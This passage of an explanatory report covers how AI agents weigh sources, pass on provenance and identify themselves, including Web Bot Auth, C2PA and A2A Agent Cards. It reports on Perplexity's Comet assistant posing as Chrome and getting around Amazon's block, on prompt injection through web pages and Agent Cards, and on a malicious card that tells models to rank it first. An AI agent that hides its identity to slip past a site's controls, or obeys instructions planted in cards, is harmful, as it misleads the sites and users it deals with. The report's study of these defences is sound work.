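Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers sharply when the links changed. Haiku and Sonnet now accepted most of the claims with a single origin. They had done almost perfectly in the first test, but apparently by responding to the weak source's wording. When Jiao and colleagues made the origin pages describe their claim as a personal guess, no model presented more than 4 of 100 claims as established, regardless of the links.

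The researchers acknowledge that a model that accepted both neutral versions may have detected the difference and treated one origin as enough. The percentages also depend on which model wrote the scenarios. The five commercial models with high error rates had an average error rate of 67% on Opus's scenarios, but 31% and 39% on smaller sets written by o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The split between better and worse commercial models held in all three sets. Jiao and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2026, so the strongest current models are missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they tested separately, did follow the links, accepting 18 of the 100 claims with one origin and 99 of those with two.

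### Reading the links without using them

Some models can't read a chain of sources reliably. Jiao and colleagues described a piece of news passing from a witness through up to six more people, and asked which of them had heard it first-hand. Four of the twelve models made no mistakes. GPT-4o also made none when the story was in ordinary sentences, but when given an explicit list of who told whom, it mistook 29 of 60 second-hand reports for first-hand ones. GPT-4.1 and Haiku did better with the list. Structured data isn't always easier for a model to read than prose, which matters for a format like C2PA that consists largely of nested lists.

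Other models read the links correctly but did not use them in their answers. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the origin in 84 of the 100 neutral scenarios that had a single origin. In its ordinary answers, it still presented the claim as established in 98 of those 100 scenarios.

Among the six models with the highest error rates, 79% of the answers that accepted a weak claim cited agreement between several sources as a reason. This suggests that the models accepted weak claims because they counted pages without checking whether the pages were independent.

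*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, in the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, product or place, such as a date of birth, and had to pick an answer. When the tables came from different kinds of source, the models as a group favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The paper also found that models can count even an exact copy as extra evidence.

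The researchers then found that repeating the social media user's table swayed the models much more than attributing it to a second user. When the table appeared twice, both times from the same user, every model switched to the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When the table appeared once with two users named above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government agency's version.

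Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition on Gemma 3 4B by up to 79% while keeping most of its preference for official sources. The models couldn't reason in writing during the test, and they are small or old by current standards, so newer agents may well do better. The government agencies were only names in a prompt. On the web, anyone can type such a name, so a model that prefers official sources is easier to fool unless something verifies who the source is.

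### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Source names produce a similar gap between what models can recognise and what they do. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents in the style of different publications, each labelled with a web address. The reliable sources were Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia, and the others were Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site and rambling texts with no known author. The facts were invented, and the models were instructed to disregard untrustworthy documents.

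The table gives each model's range of error rates across sources. In the first task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, and the right response was "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a summary without using anything from the unreliable document.

| Model | Only a bad source | Conflicting sources | Writing a summary |
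|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 20–79% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–79% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% | 41–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 5–67% |

The models were fairly good at choosing the better of two documents, but when the bad document was the only one with an answer, most of them used it almost every time. An agent checking a photograph is often in this position, because it has no other file to compare it with.

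The summary results look worse than they are because the highest error rates in that column all involve Reddit, which a sensible writer might use with care. Using fan fiction as a source is more clearly a mistake. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source", then included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. Failures like this are one argument for filtering out bad sources before the model sees them.

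Differences between real news sites had even less effect in the Learn2Discern benchmark. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a particular figure and asked again. They ran about 670,000 trials using 132 sites with known reliability ratings. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.

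A model that weighs sources well should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.03 for GPT-5. Newer and larger models were better at accepting true figures and rejecting false ones, but no better at weighing sources. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

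These scores probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Four-fifths of the figures were wrong by a factor of two or three, and a model that can already answer correctly should reject a wrong figure from any site. A more informative version had models rate each site's reliability before answering again. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional ones, so the models had a fair amount of information about the sites. But the changes in their answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings. Asking for a rating first did help, raising the correlation between the changes in answers and the professional ratings from about 0.03 to 0.09.

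A familiar news outlet's name, by contrast, can have a large effect. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave seven open vision models, with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters, screenshots of news articles under the names of eight real outlets, from the New York Times to the National Enquirer. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B most closely. Each article came in two versions with the same facts, one well sourced and the other with anonymous sources and sensational language.

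Liao and Cao found that the masthead influenced credibility judgements more than the quality of the sourcing did in five of seven models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence. The model's odds of calling an article credible were equivalent to about 83% "yes" for a poorly sourced article under a respected masthead and about 27% for a well-sourced one under a tabloid masthead. When the model was asked whether the article cited specific named sources, its answer depended on the text and hardly at all on the masthead.

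The main question was whether the screenshot showed "a credible, trustworthy news source", so it's unsurprising that the source's name mattered more than the article. A single instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet removed 89% of the masthead's advantage. Relying on the masthead is dangerous in practice because anyone can put a newspaper's logo on a picture. Liao and Cao point out that the masthead is not a verifiable provenance signal, but the models respond to it as if it were good evidence of who published the article.

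Models seem to use a source's track record better when it is in the prompt than when they have to remember it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 20-week log of river forecasts by two invented villagers. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models trusted the more accurate villager's new forecasts more, by 15 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Five of the six also trusted that villager more about natural causes of local events, but hardly more about spiritual ones. The models therefore used evidence about a source when it was in the prompt and clearly relevant to the question.

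### Raw records and stated conclusions

A developer who wants a model to use provenance can give it the raw record, a conclusion drawn from the record, or something in between. Jiao and colleagues compared several options on 30 of their weak-source scenarios. GPT-4o-mini, the worst performer, still received all five pages each time.

| Extra help for GPT-4o-mini | Weak claims presented as established |
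|---|---|
| The full citation graph | 22 of 30 |
| The pages where the citations end | 6 of 30 |
| Its own written diagnosis of the sources | 4 of 30 |
| The verdict that the claim has a weak origin | 0 of 30 |

Giving GPT-4o-mini the citation graph helped far less than giving it the verdict, even though the graph contained everything it needed to reach that verdict. GPT-4.1-mini needed only an instruction to trace the sources. Asking for general step-by-step reasoning was less useful. When Jiao and colleagues tried this on all 100 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell only from 96% to 89%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 74% to 63%.

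A small test with real errors gave a similar result. Jiao and colleagues collected ten false or unsupported claims that had spread from unsourced Wikipedia edits, including one that the children's book character Amelia Bedelia was based on a maid in Cameroon. After reading pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented seven of the ten as established. Adding the original unsourced edit made no difference, because the model treated it as another source that agreed. Adding a page that explained the error reduced the number to one. Claude Opus accepted one claim when given only the pages that repeated the claims, and none with either addition, but it had learned some of the corrections in training. Ten cases are too few for precise rates, but they show that the pattern isn't limited to invented facts.

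Models seem to use provenance information more readily when someone has already stated what it means. The experiments with authorship labels also fit this pattern, since those labels state a conclusion in a few words and models respond to them strongly, sometimes too strongly.

### Passing the conclusion to another agent

In many agent systems, one model reads the sources and writes a briefing, and another, often cheaper, model answers the user from the briefing alone. If the first model leaves out a warning, the second can't recover it.

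Jiao and colleagues tested this with four OpenAI models. Each model wrote a short briefing on the five pages, then answered the question without seeing the pages again. In a second version, the model also received the label it had chosen for the sources from a fixed list, which included "independent primary sources" and "circular reporting". In a third, the briefing and label came from Claude Opus, which had labelled all 100 scenarios correctly.

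| Model | Weak sources it labelled correctly | Errors with its own briefing | Errors with its own briefing and label | Errors with Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 73 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 97 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

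GPT-4o recognised nearly every weak source when asked to label it, but its briefings usually didn't convey the problem. Attaching the label cut its errors from 76 to 3. When Opus wrote the label, the four models made no errors in 400 answers about weak claims and accepted all 384 well-supported claims.

The conclusion worked exactly as well in a fixed English sentence as in a structured data field. Free prose was slightly worse. When Opus was instructed to write a briefing explaining how well grounded the claim was, the four models again accepted no weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 good ones. Opus's prose sometimes added doubts about things other than independence.

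The models followed wrong labels as faithfully as correct ones. When Jiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1-mini choosing the labels, it wrongly described the sources as independent in 41 scenarios. The four answering models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers based on those wrong labels, and in none of the 236 answers based on correct ones. A reliable handoff therefore depends almost entirely on the labelling model.

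The labelling model need not be expensive. Of the 20 models that Jiao and colleagues tested as labellers, nine got every scenario and control right, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the nine, although it had presented 29 of the 100 weak claims as established in its ordinary answers. But developers need to test a labeller on good sources as well as weak ones. Mistral 7B caught all 100 weak sources only because it called almost everything weak, including 95 of the 96 well-supported claims.

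Warnings can also disappear before any agent starts work. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini presented no weak claims as established when every page kept the original warning, and two when only the first page had it. The number rose to 23 when the search results left out the first page and returned only copies that stated the claims confidently. For Claude Haiku, the number rose from 0 to 5.

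### What this suggests for C2PA results

A C2PA record is more like the citation graph than the verdict. The AI origin of a retouched picture, for example, may appear only in an ingredient. If a developer pastes the whole record into the prompt, the model has to find that information and then use it when answering. Jiao and colleagues' results suggest that software should do the tracing, and that the model should also receive a plain statement of the result, such as "A generative model made the original picture, and a person later edited it." Nobody has tested whether such a sentence works as well for pictures as the verdict did for citations.

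The statement would have to be more specific than the usual one-word result. The verdict in *LaunderBench* stated how well supported the claim was, which is what the model had to judge. "Trusted" in C2PA describes only the signer, and a model that follows labels as closely as these four did could easily assume it covers more than that. A fixed list of labels can also leave out a case that matters. Jiao and colleagues found that theirs had no label for a claim with one good source that other pages repeat, so they added a count of independent sources.

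The perfect handoff scores also depend on the verdict being correct. C2PA validators sometimes disagree, and an agent that receives only the verdict cannot detect this. The experiment had only one claim per handoff and one answering step, whereas real tasks often involve many claims and several agents. Nobody tried to forge the label. The citation links were always visible and correct, but web pages often copy one another without attribution.

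A test with real C2PA results would first have to confirm that the record reaches the model. In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes uploading a picture with a Content Credential that OpenAI's public checker could read. The copy available inside the chat appeared to have lost the credential. This is one unconfirmed report, but a model given such a copy would fail the test without having received the record.

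The test would also have to measure decisions, because an agent can cite a record without relying on it. *TRACER* (2026), which describes a way for agents to link their claims to the tool results behind them, notes that checking such a link "does not prove that the model internally used the evidence causally". A stronger test would keep the picture the same, change only the C2PA result, and check whether this changes the agent's decision to approve or reject the insurance claim. It could then pass the case to a second agent and check whether the decision stays the same.

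## How does an agent prove to a website who runs it?

Labels and provenance records describe content that an agent reads. When the agent requests a web page, the website's software is the reader and has to identify who sent the request. A shop needs to tell senders apart if it wants to admit one company's shopping agent, slow down another's and refuse a scraper that copies its prices.

### Names and address lists

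The simplest method is for the agent to name itself in the User-Agent header. Nothing checks this name, so a scraper can call itself ChatGPT-User.

The header also causes trouble for honest operators. Many agents run on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that such an agent may have to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, even when its operator wants the site to know that it is an agent.

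A site can also compare the IP address a request came from with a list that the agent's operator publishes. An address is harder to fake than a name, but most operators rent their servers from cloud companies. The cloud company lists the addresses as its own and the operator lists some of them again, but neither list is strong evidence of who is renting the machine. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Address lists don't help with an agent that runs in a browser on someone's own computer, because its requests come from that person's home connection.

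An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each site. This works between business partners, but not for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures, so the operator and the site don't need any earlier arrangement. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Their draft describes a process with four main steps:

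1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file, called a key directory, at a standard location on its own website.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign parts of each request, and includes the address of the operator's website.
3. The shop's server reads that address, fetches the directory and finds the right key.
4. The server checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key, so that it doesn't have to fetch the directory for every request.

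A signed request for a product page might look like this, with the key identifier and signature shortened:

```
GET /products/blue-kettle HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1791000000;
                 expires=1791000300;
                 keyid="ba3e64...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
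Signature: sig=:abc...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary web request. The others contain the fields that the draft requires:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `@authority` | The site the request is for, here shop.example. The agent may sign the full page address instead |
| `signature-agent` | The address that leads to the operator's public key |
| `created` and `expires` | When the signature starts and stops being valid, in seconds since the start of 1970. Here it lasts five minutes, from 04:00 UTC on 3 October 2026 |
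| `keyid` | A short code computed from the public key, which shows the server which key to use |
| `tag` | A fixed text marking this as a Web Bot Auth signature, since other systems sign web requests in the same format |

The signature covers all these fields, so changing any of them makes the check fail. Because the destination is one of them, a shop that receives a signed request can't pass it off as a visit to a different shop. The expiry time limits how long anyone can reuse a copied request, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours.

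In the example, the minimum signature covers the shop but not the page, so until it expires it would also be valid on a different request to the same shop. The draft encourages agents to sign the page's path and the type of request too. To protect the contents of an order, an agent must also add a hash of the request's body and sign it. Meunier and Major left these additions optional, partly because most automated requests only fetch a page, but a shop that takes orders from agents would have good reason to require them.

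The server has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it stored keys alone, it could attribute one operator's request to another, and the wronged operator would have no way to notice.

Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish three results. A request is *verified* if the signature and key pass, *invalid* if a check fails, and *unverified* if the server couldn't get enough information to decide. An unreachable directory makes a request unverified, which is not evidence about the agent's honesty. If an operator's website breaks, many shops could lose the ability to verify its agents at once, so a server that already holds the key should keep using it during the outage. If the directory loads but no longer lists the key, the server must stop accepting it.

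Removing a key from the directory is also the only remedy if the key is stolen, because the draft has no way to revoke keys. A stolen key keeps working at each site until that site refreshes its copy of the directory, which could take a day with the settings in the draft's sample directory.

### The draft's standing

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft in September 2026. The draft is meant to become a formal standard, but the group can still change or replace it. The September version expires on 5 March 2027.

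Some software was signing requests before then. Meunier and Major mention deployments that still send the operator's address in an older format, and their change log lists implementations in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. Cloudflare runs a demonstration server for developers. A company that carries a website's traffic can check signatures for it and pass on the result. But Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests carry no signature.

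### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid Web Bot Auth signature shows that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed the request. This doesn't by itself prove who runs the agent, although Web Bot Auth is often described that way. If the address belongs to a company the website knows, the website can reasonably conclude that the company's agent is visiting, but a stranger who registered an address yesterday can also produce a valid signature.

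A site can at least recognise an unfamiliar operator when it returns, and build up a record of how it behaves. Meunier and Major make this continuity one of the protocol's two objectives. But an operator with a bad record can move to a new address and start again, which the draft doesn't try to prevent. The system therefore works best with established operators that have a reputation to lose.

The signature doesn't identify the agent's user or show that the user approved a purchase. Meunier and Major advise against giving people individual keys, because sites could use the keys to track them across the web. They also leave delegation to a future specification. In one of their examples, a user's agent works through another company's remote browser, and both sign the request. The site can tell that the request passed through both, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

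An agent may add a line stating its purpose and sign that too. The website can then verify who made the statement, but must trust the operator that it is true. A signature also doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well. If text on a web page hijacks an agent through prompt injection, the agent's next request will still have a valid signature.

A missing signature, like a missing provenance record, proves very little. Meunier and Major write that a site "has learned nothing about the sender", who could be a person, an honest bot or someone trying to hide.

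### How shops treated agents that named themselves

The draft is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". Operators may not want recognition if sites use it to turn their agents away.

The best available evidence comes from *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study by the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI. The study used two automated clients to visit shopping sites. One was a simple program that downloads pages, and the other was a headless browser, a real browser that runs without a visible window. Both gave a name and their operator's web address in the User-Agent header, and neither tried to get past a barrier.

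The researchers fully assessed four large merchants. An airline, a resort and a hotel refused both the simple program and the headless browser at the pages with prices. The fourth, a subscription service, let the headless browser read everything but sent the simple program empty pages. The researchers then visited the airline, resort and hotel with an AI assistant operating a person's ordinary browser, while the person approved each step. This browser sent its usual User-Agent text, and all three sites let it in.

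A larger test on 30 September 2026 had milder results. The researchers requested the home pages of 555 sites belonging to merchants that one of two payment companies had publicly named as clients.

| What happened at the home page | Share of sites, simple program | Share of sites, headless browser |
|---|---|---|
| The client could read the page | 75.3% | 76.2% |
| The site refused the client or set it a challenge | 15.7% | 19.5% |
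| The site sent a nearly empty page | 4.3% | 0% |
| The site didn't answer | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| The site's robots.txt file ruled out the visit | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Neither client could read the home page at 105 sites, or 18.9%. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for travel companies, though the sample had just 35 travel companies. Twelve of the 105 sites had nonetheless published an llms.txt file, a guide to a site for AI systems.

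These figures don't show that the clients were refused because they named themselves. The researchers sent no anonymous requests for comparison, so a site that blocks all automation, or all visitors from the Canadian network they used, counts as a refusal. The person's browser also differed from the other clients in more than its name. The two clients were unknown bots with no signatures, so some of the sites that refused them might admit an agent they could verify. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues suggest repeating the test with signed requests, which would show how much Web Bot Auth helps.

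At the airline, resort and hotel, the clients that announced themselves failed and the ordinary-looking browser succeeded. Three sites are too few to establish a rule, but an operator that saw these results might prefer not to announce its agent, whatever the exact cause.

Getting in wasn't enough to complete the task, because each of the four merchants left the total price or the refund terms unclear, and the agent couldn't confirm that any offer met its instructions. In a separate assessment of 330 online stores, the simple program could determine the full cost at only 18. The four merchants also offered no signed terms before purchase, so an agent would have only its own record as evidence of what a shop had promised.

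Sites could encourage agents to sign their requests by treating signed agents better, for example by allowing them more requests per minute. Punishing unsigned visitors would be much harder, because nearly all human customers send unsigned requests too.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The incentive problem is central to a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

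In a letter titled *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), says that Amazon found Comet's assistant in its store in August 2025, presenting itself as Google Chrome. According to Kaba, Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Kaba alleges that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the block.

In its letter, Amazon argues that a store must be able to recognise agents to monitor them, restrict harmful behaviour and protect customers' data. Amazon cites reports that attackers could manipulate Comet through prompt injection. It also complains that the assistant may not choose the best price or delivery option, and that it bypasses a shopping experience in which Amazon has invested billions of dollars.

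Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop customers from using their own assistants. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that Comet stores Amazon passwords only on the user's device. It later told the appeals court that its agent acts the same way as a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

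Perplexity also had a practical reason to stay anonymous. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, notes that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't authorised in the store. Perplexity then declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon was asking Perplexity both to name its agent and to accept Amazon's decision on whether to admit it. Since Amazon had already decided against that, Perplexity had little to gain from identifying the agent.

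Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts until the case was decided. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold about a week later. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August.

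The appeals court reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the assistant is a tool. It concluded that the user accessed the store, because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

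The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open claims based on contracts or other laws, and an agent whose servers contact a shop directly might be treated differently. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether this leaves Perplexity's users exposed to legal claims instead. If so, a customer could be liable because a software company chose not to identify its product.

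MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the full court refused Amazon's request to reconsider. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This dispute could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended heavily on how those servers behave.

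Web Bot Auth would have let Amazon recognise Comet more reliably, but it wouldn't have given Perplexity a reason to cooperate. It would also be awkward in a product like Comet, which sends requests from the user's computer. Perplexity would have to put a signing key on every user's machine, where it would be hard to protect, or have its own servers sign each request. Giving each user a separate key would limit the damage if one were stolen, but would create the tracking problem that Meunier and Major warn about.

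Staying anonymous isn't a dependable strategy either. In September 2026 Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon recognised both Muse and Comet without being told what they were, and de Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite research showing that sites can distinguish browsing agents by their behaviour. An operator that withholds its agent's name may therefore delay detection only briefly, and the site will have less reason to trust it afterwards.

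## How do agents identify one another?

A website mainly has to decide whether to let an agent in. An agent that gives work to another agent takes a bigger risk, because it hands over data and then relies on the answer. Suppose the insurer's claims agent wants a repair estimate for the dented door and finds an agent that seems to belong to a local garage. Three questions matter before the two agents do business:

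- Who is this agent? Someone else could have set it up under the garage's name.
- For whom does it act? The garage needs to know whether the insurer really authorised the request.
- Is what it says true? The garage's real agent could still quote an inflated price.

A good answer to one of these reveals little about the others.

Most published work on the subject concerns Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations now support the protocol, according to the two-part developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). A2A lets one agent delegate a task to another without seeing the other agent's model, tools or memory, whereas MCP connects an agent to its own tools.

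### What an Agent Card contains

An A2A agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that describes the agent to others. The standard location is `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the operator's website. The garage's card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Northside Garage Estimates",
  "description": "Estimates repair costs from photographs.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "provider": {
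    "organization": "Northside Garage",
    "url": "https://garage.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://garage.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["image/jpeg"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "dent-estimate",
    "name": "Dent repair estimate",
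    "description": "Prices dent repairs, including paint.",
    "tags": ["cars", "repairs"],
    "examples": ["What would it cost to repair this door?"]
  }]
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines 14 fields. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) identifies four that contain ordinary language for a model to read.

| Field | What it contains | Mandatory | Free text |
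|---|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | What the agent is and does | Yes | Yes |
| `skills` | Each task it offers, with keywords and sample requests | Yes | Yes |
| `provider` | The organisation behind it and a web address | No | Yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Where and in what format to send tasks | Yes | No |
| `version`, `capabilities`, `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Technical details | Yes | No |
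| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | How a client must log in | No | No |
| `signatures` | Digital signatures over the card | No | No |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | Links to instructions and an icon | No | No |

Because `provider` is optional, a card can follow the standard without naming anyone responsible for the agent.

The free text in an Agent Card has a commercial purpose because a model reads the skills when deciding which agent to hire. Ghumare therefore calls the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". In the mock shopping experiment, some sellers gained sales by rewriting their descriptions for AI shoppers, and Agent Card writers have the same incentive. The text can also contain a prompt injection, which could affect the client's agent before the two agents exchange any messages.

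### What signing a card adds

To sign a card, software rewrites it in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that two copies with the same content produce the same bytes. It then signs those bytes. The signature comes with a code that identifies the matching public key, and can include a web address where a client can find that key. Before checking the signature, the client puts its own copy of the card into the same form.

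As Ghumare explains, a signature protects a card's integrity, but the client must still decide whether it wants to work with the organisation behind the key. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* therefore overstates what signed cards do when it describes them as "cryptographic identity verification". As with a C2PA record from an unknown signer, a stranger could sign a card in the garage's name with a new key, and the check would pass. If the insurer already had the garage's public key from an earlier contract, the same check would be strong evidence of who published the card.

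Even then, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out, the card's claims about what the agent does could be deceptive.

### One exchange, step by step

The insurer's agent can find the garage's card at the standard location, through a catalogue of agents, or at an address a developer has entered in advance. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* notes that the protocol doesn't define a standard interface for catalogues. Ghumare still lists the lack of a standard registry as a gap in version 1.0, so each company has to decide which catalogue to trust.

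| Step | Identity check | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Find the card's address | None in A2A itself | The user, catalogue or developer supplied the right address |
| Download the card | The secure web connection confirms the domain name | The domain belongs to the garage |
| Verify the signature, if there is one | The card is what the key's holder signed | The key's holder is the garage |
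| Choose an agent | None | The card describes the agent's skills truthfully |
| Log in, if the card requires it | The garage's server checks the client's password, token or certificate | The insurer approved this particular task |
| Send the photograph and receive an estimate | The server should let only authorised clients see the task | The garage's agent does the work properly and reports it honestly |

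Most of the login methods protect the garage by letting its server require proof of identity from the insurer's agent. The insurer's agent, however, gets its information about the garage mainly from the garage's own card.

If the garage's agent needs permission to order a part, it can also pause the task by marking it as waiting for authorisation. The insurer's agent may agree, refuse or pass the request to a person. Ghumare stresses that this status doesn't grant permission, and that an agent must not assume that permission given during one pause covers later messages.

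### Agent Cards in public use

In 2026, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million web domains for Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones. Companies can also keep cards in private catalogues, which this search couldn't reach, so the count is weak evidence of how many organisations use A2A internally. But it suggests that few agents are yet open to strangers on the public web.

Two people independently read all 310 cards and agreed on how to classify 300. After they discussed the other 10, their final count was 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a statement that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. A model choosing an agent could take this as an instruction, though a person might dismiss it as boasting.

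The researchers used these cards and earlier work on prompt injection to define ten classes of problem:

| Purpose | Classes |
|---|---|
| Influence which agent the client chooses | Direct instructions to the model, inflated or unsupported claims, text meant to sway an automated checker |
| Misdescribe what the agent does | False skills, skills that become risky in combination, skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
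| Escape detection | Disguised characters, large amounts of irrelevant text, misleading addresses, missing or contradictory details |

The boundary between advertising and manipulation isn't sharp, which may be why all ten disagreements were over whether a card was harmless or suspicious.

### Checking a card before contact

The same researchers built SecCard, a program that checks a card before the agent acts on it. The program first confirms that the mandatory fields are present, then uses fixed rules to look for warning signs such as hidden characters. Finally, a separate language model reads the text and classifies the card as harmless, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so the most a malicious card can do is cause a wrong classification.

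The main experiments tested only the judge. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried nine models on the 310 real cards, on 600 altered versions of harmless cards, and on 260 bad cards written by Claude. Five of the nine show the range:

| Judge | Real bad cards caught | Real harmless cards flagged | Altered cards caught | Claude-written bad cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
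| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

The real bad cards are the 27 suspicious ones and the malicious one. The last two columns use a stricter rule, under which a judge gets no credit for calling a malicious card suspicious.

GPT-5.5 was the best all-round judge, but 14 of the 39 real cards it flagged were harmless. That would be tolerable if a person reviewed them, but less so if an agent silently refused to deal with those businesses. Haiku caught every bad card but also flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. For cards altered to include inflated claims, like those in the Einstein card, the share caught ranged from 17% for Phi-4 to 100% for GPT-5.5.

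The altered cards didn't come from attackers who had studied the checker and tried again, so the checker could perform worse against determined attackers. The researchers also didn't test whether the altered cards would have fooled a working agent. The check covers only the card's text, so a dishonest operator with a modest, well-written card would pass it.

### Look-alike cards and hidden abilities

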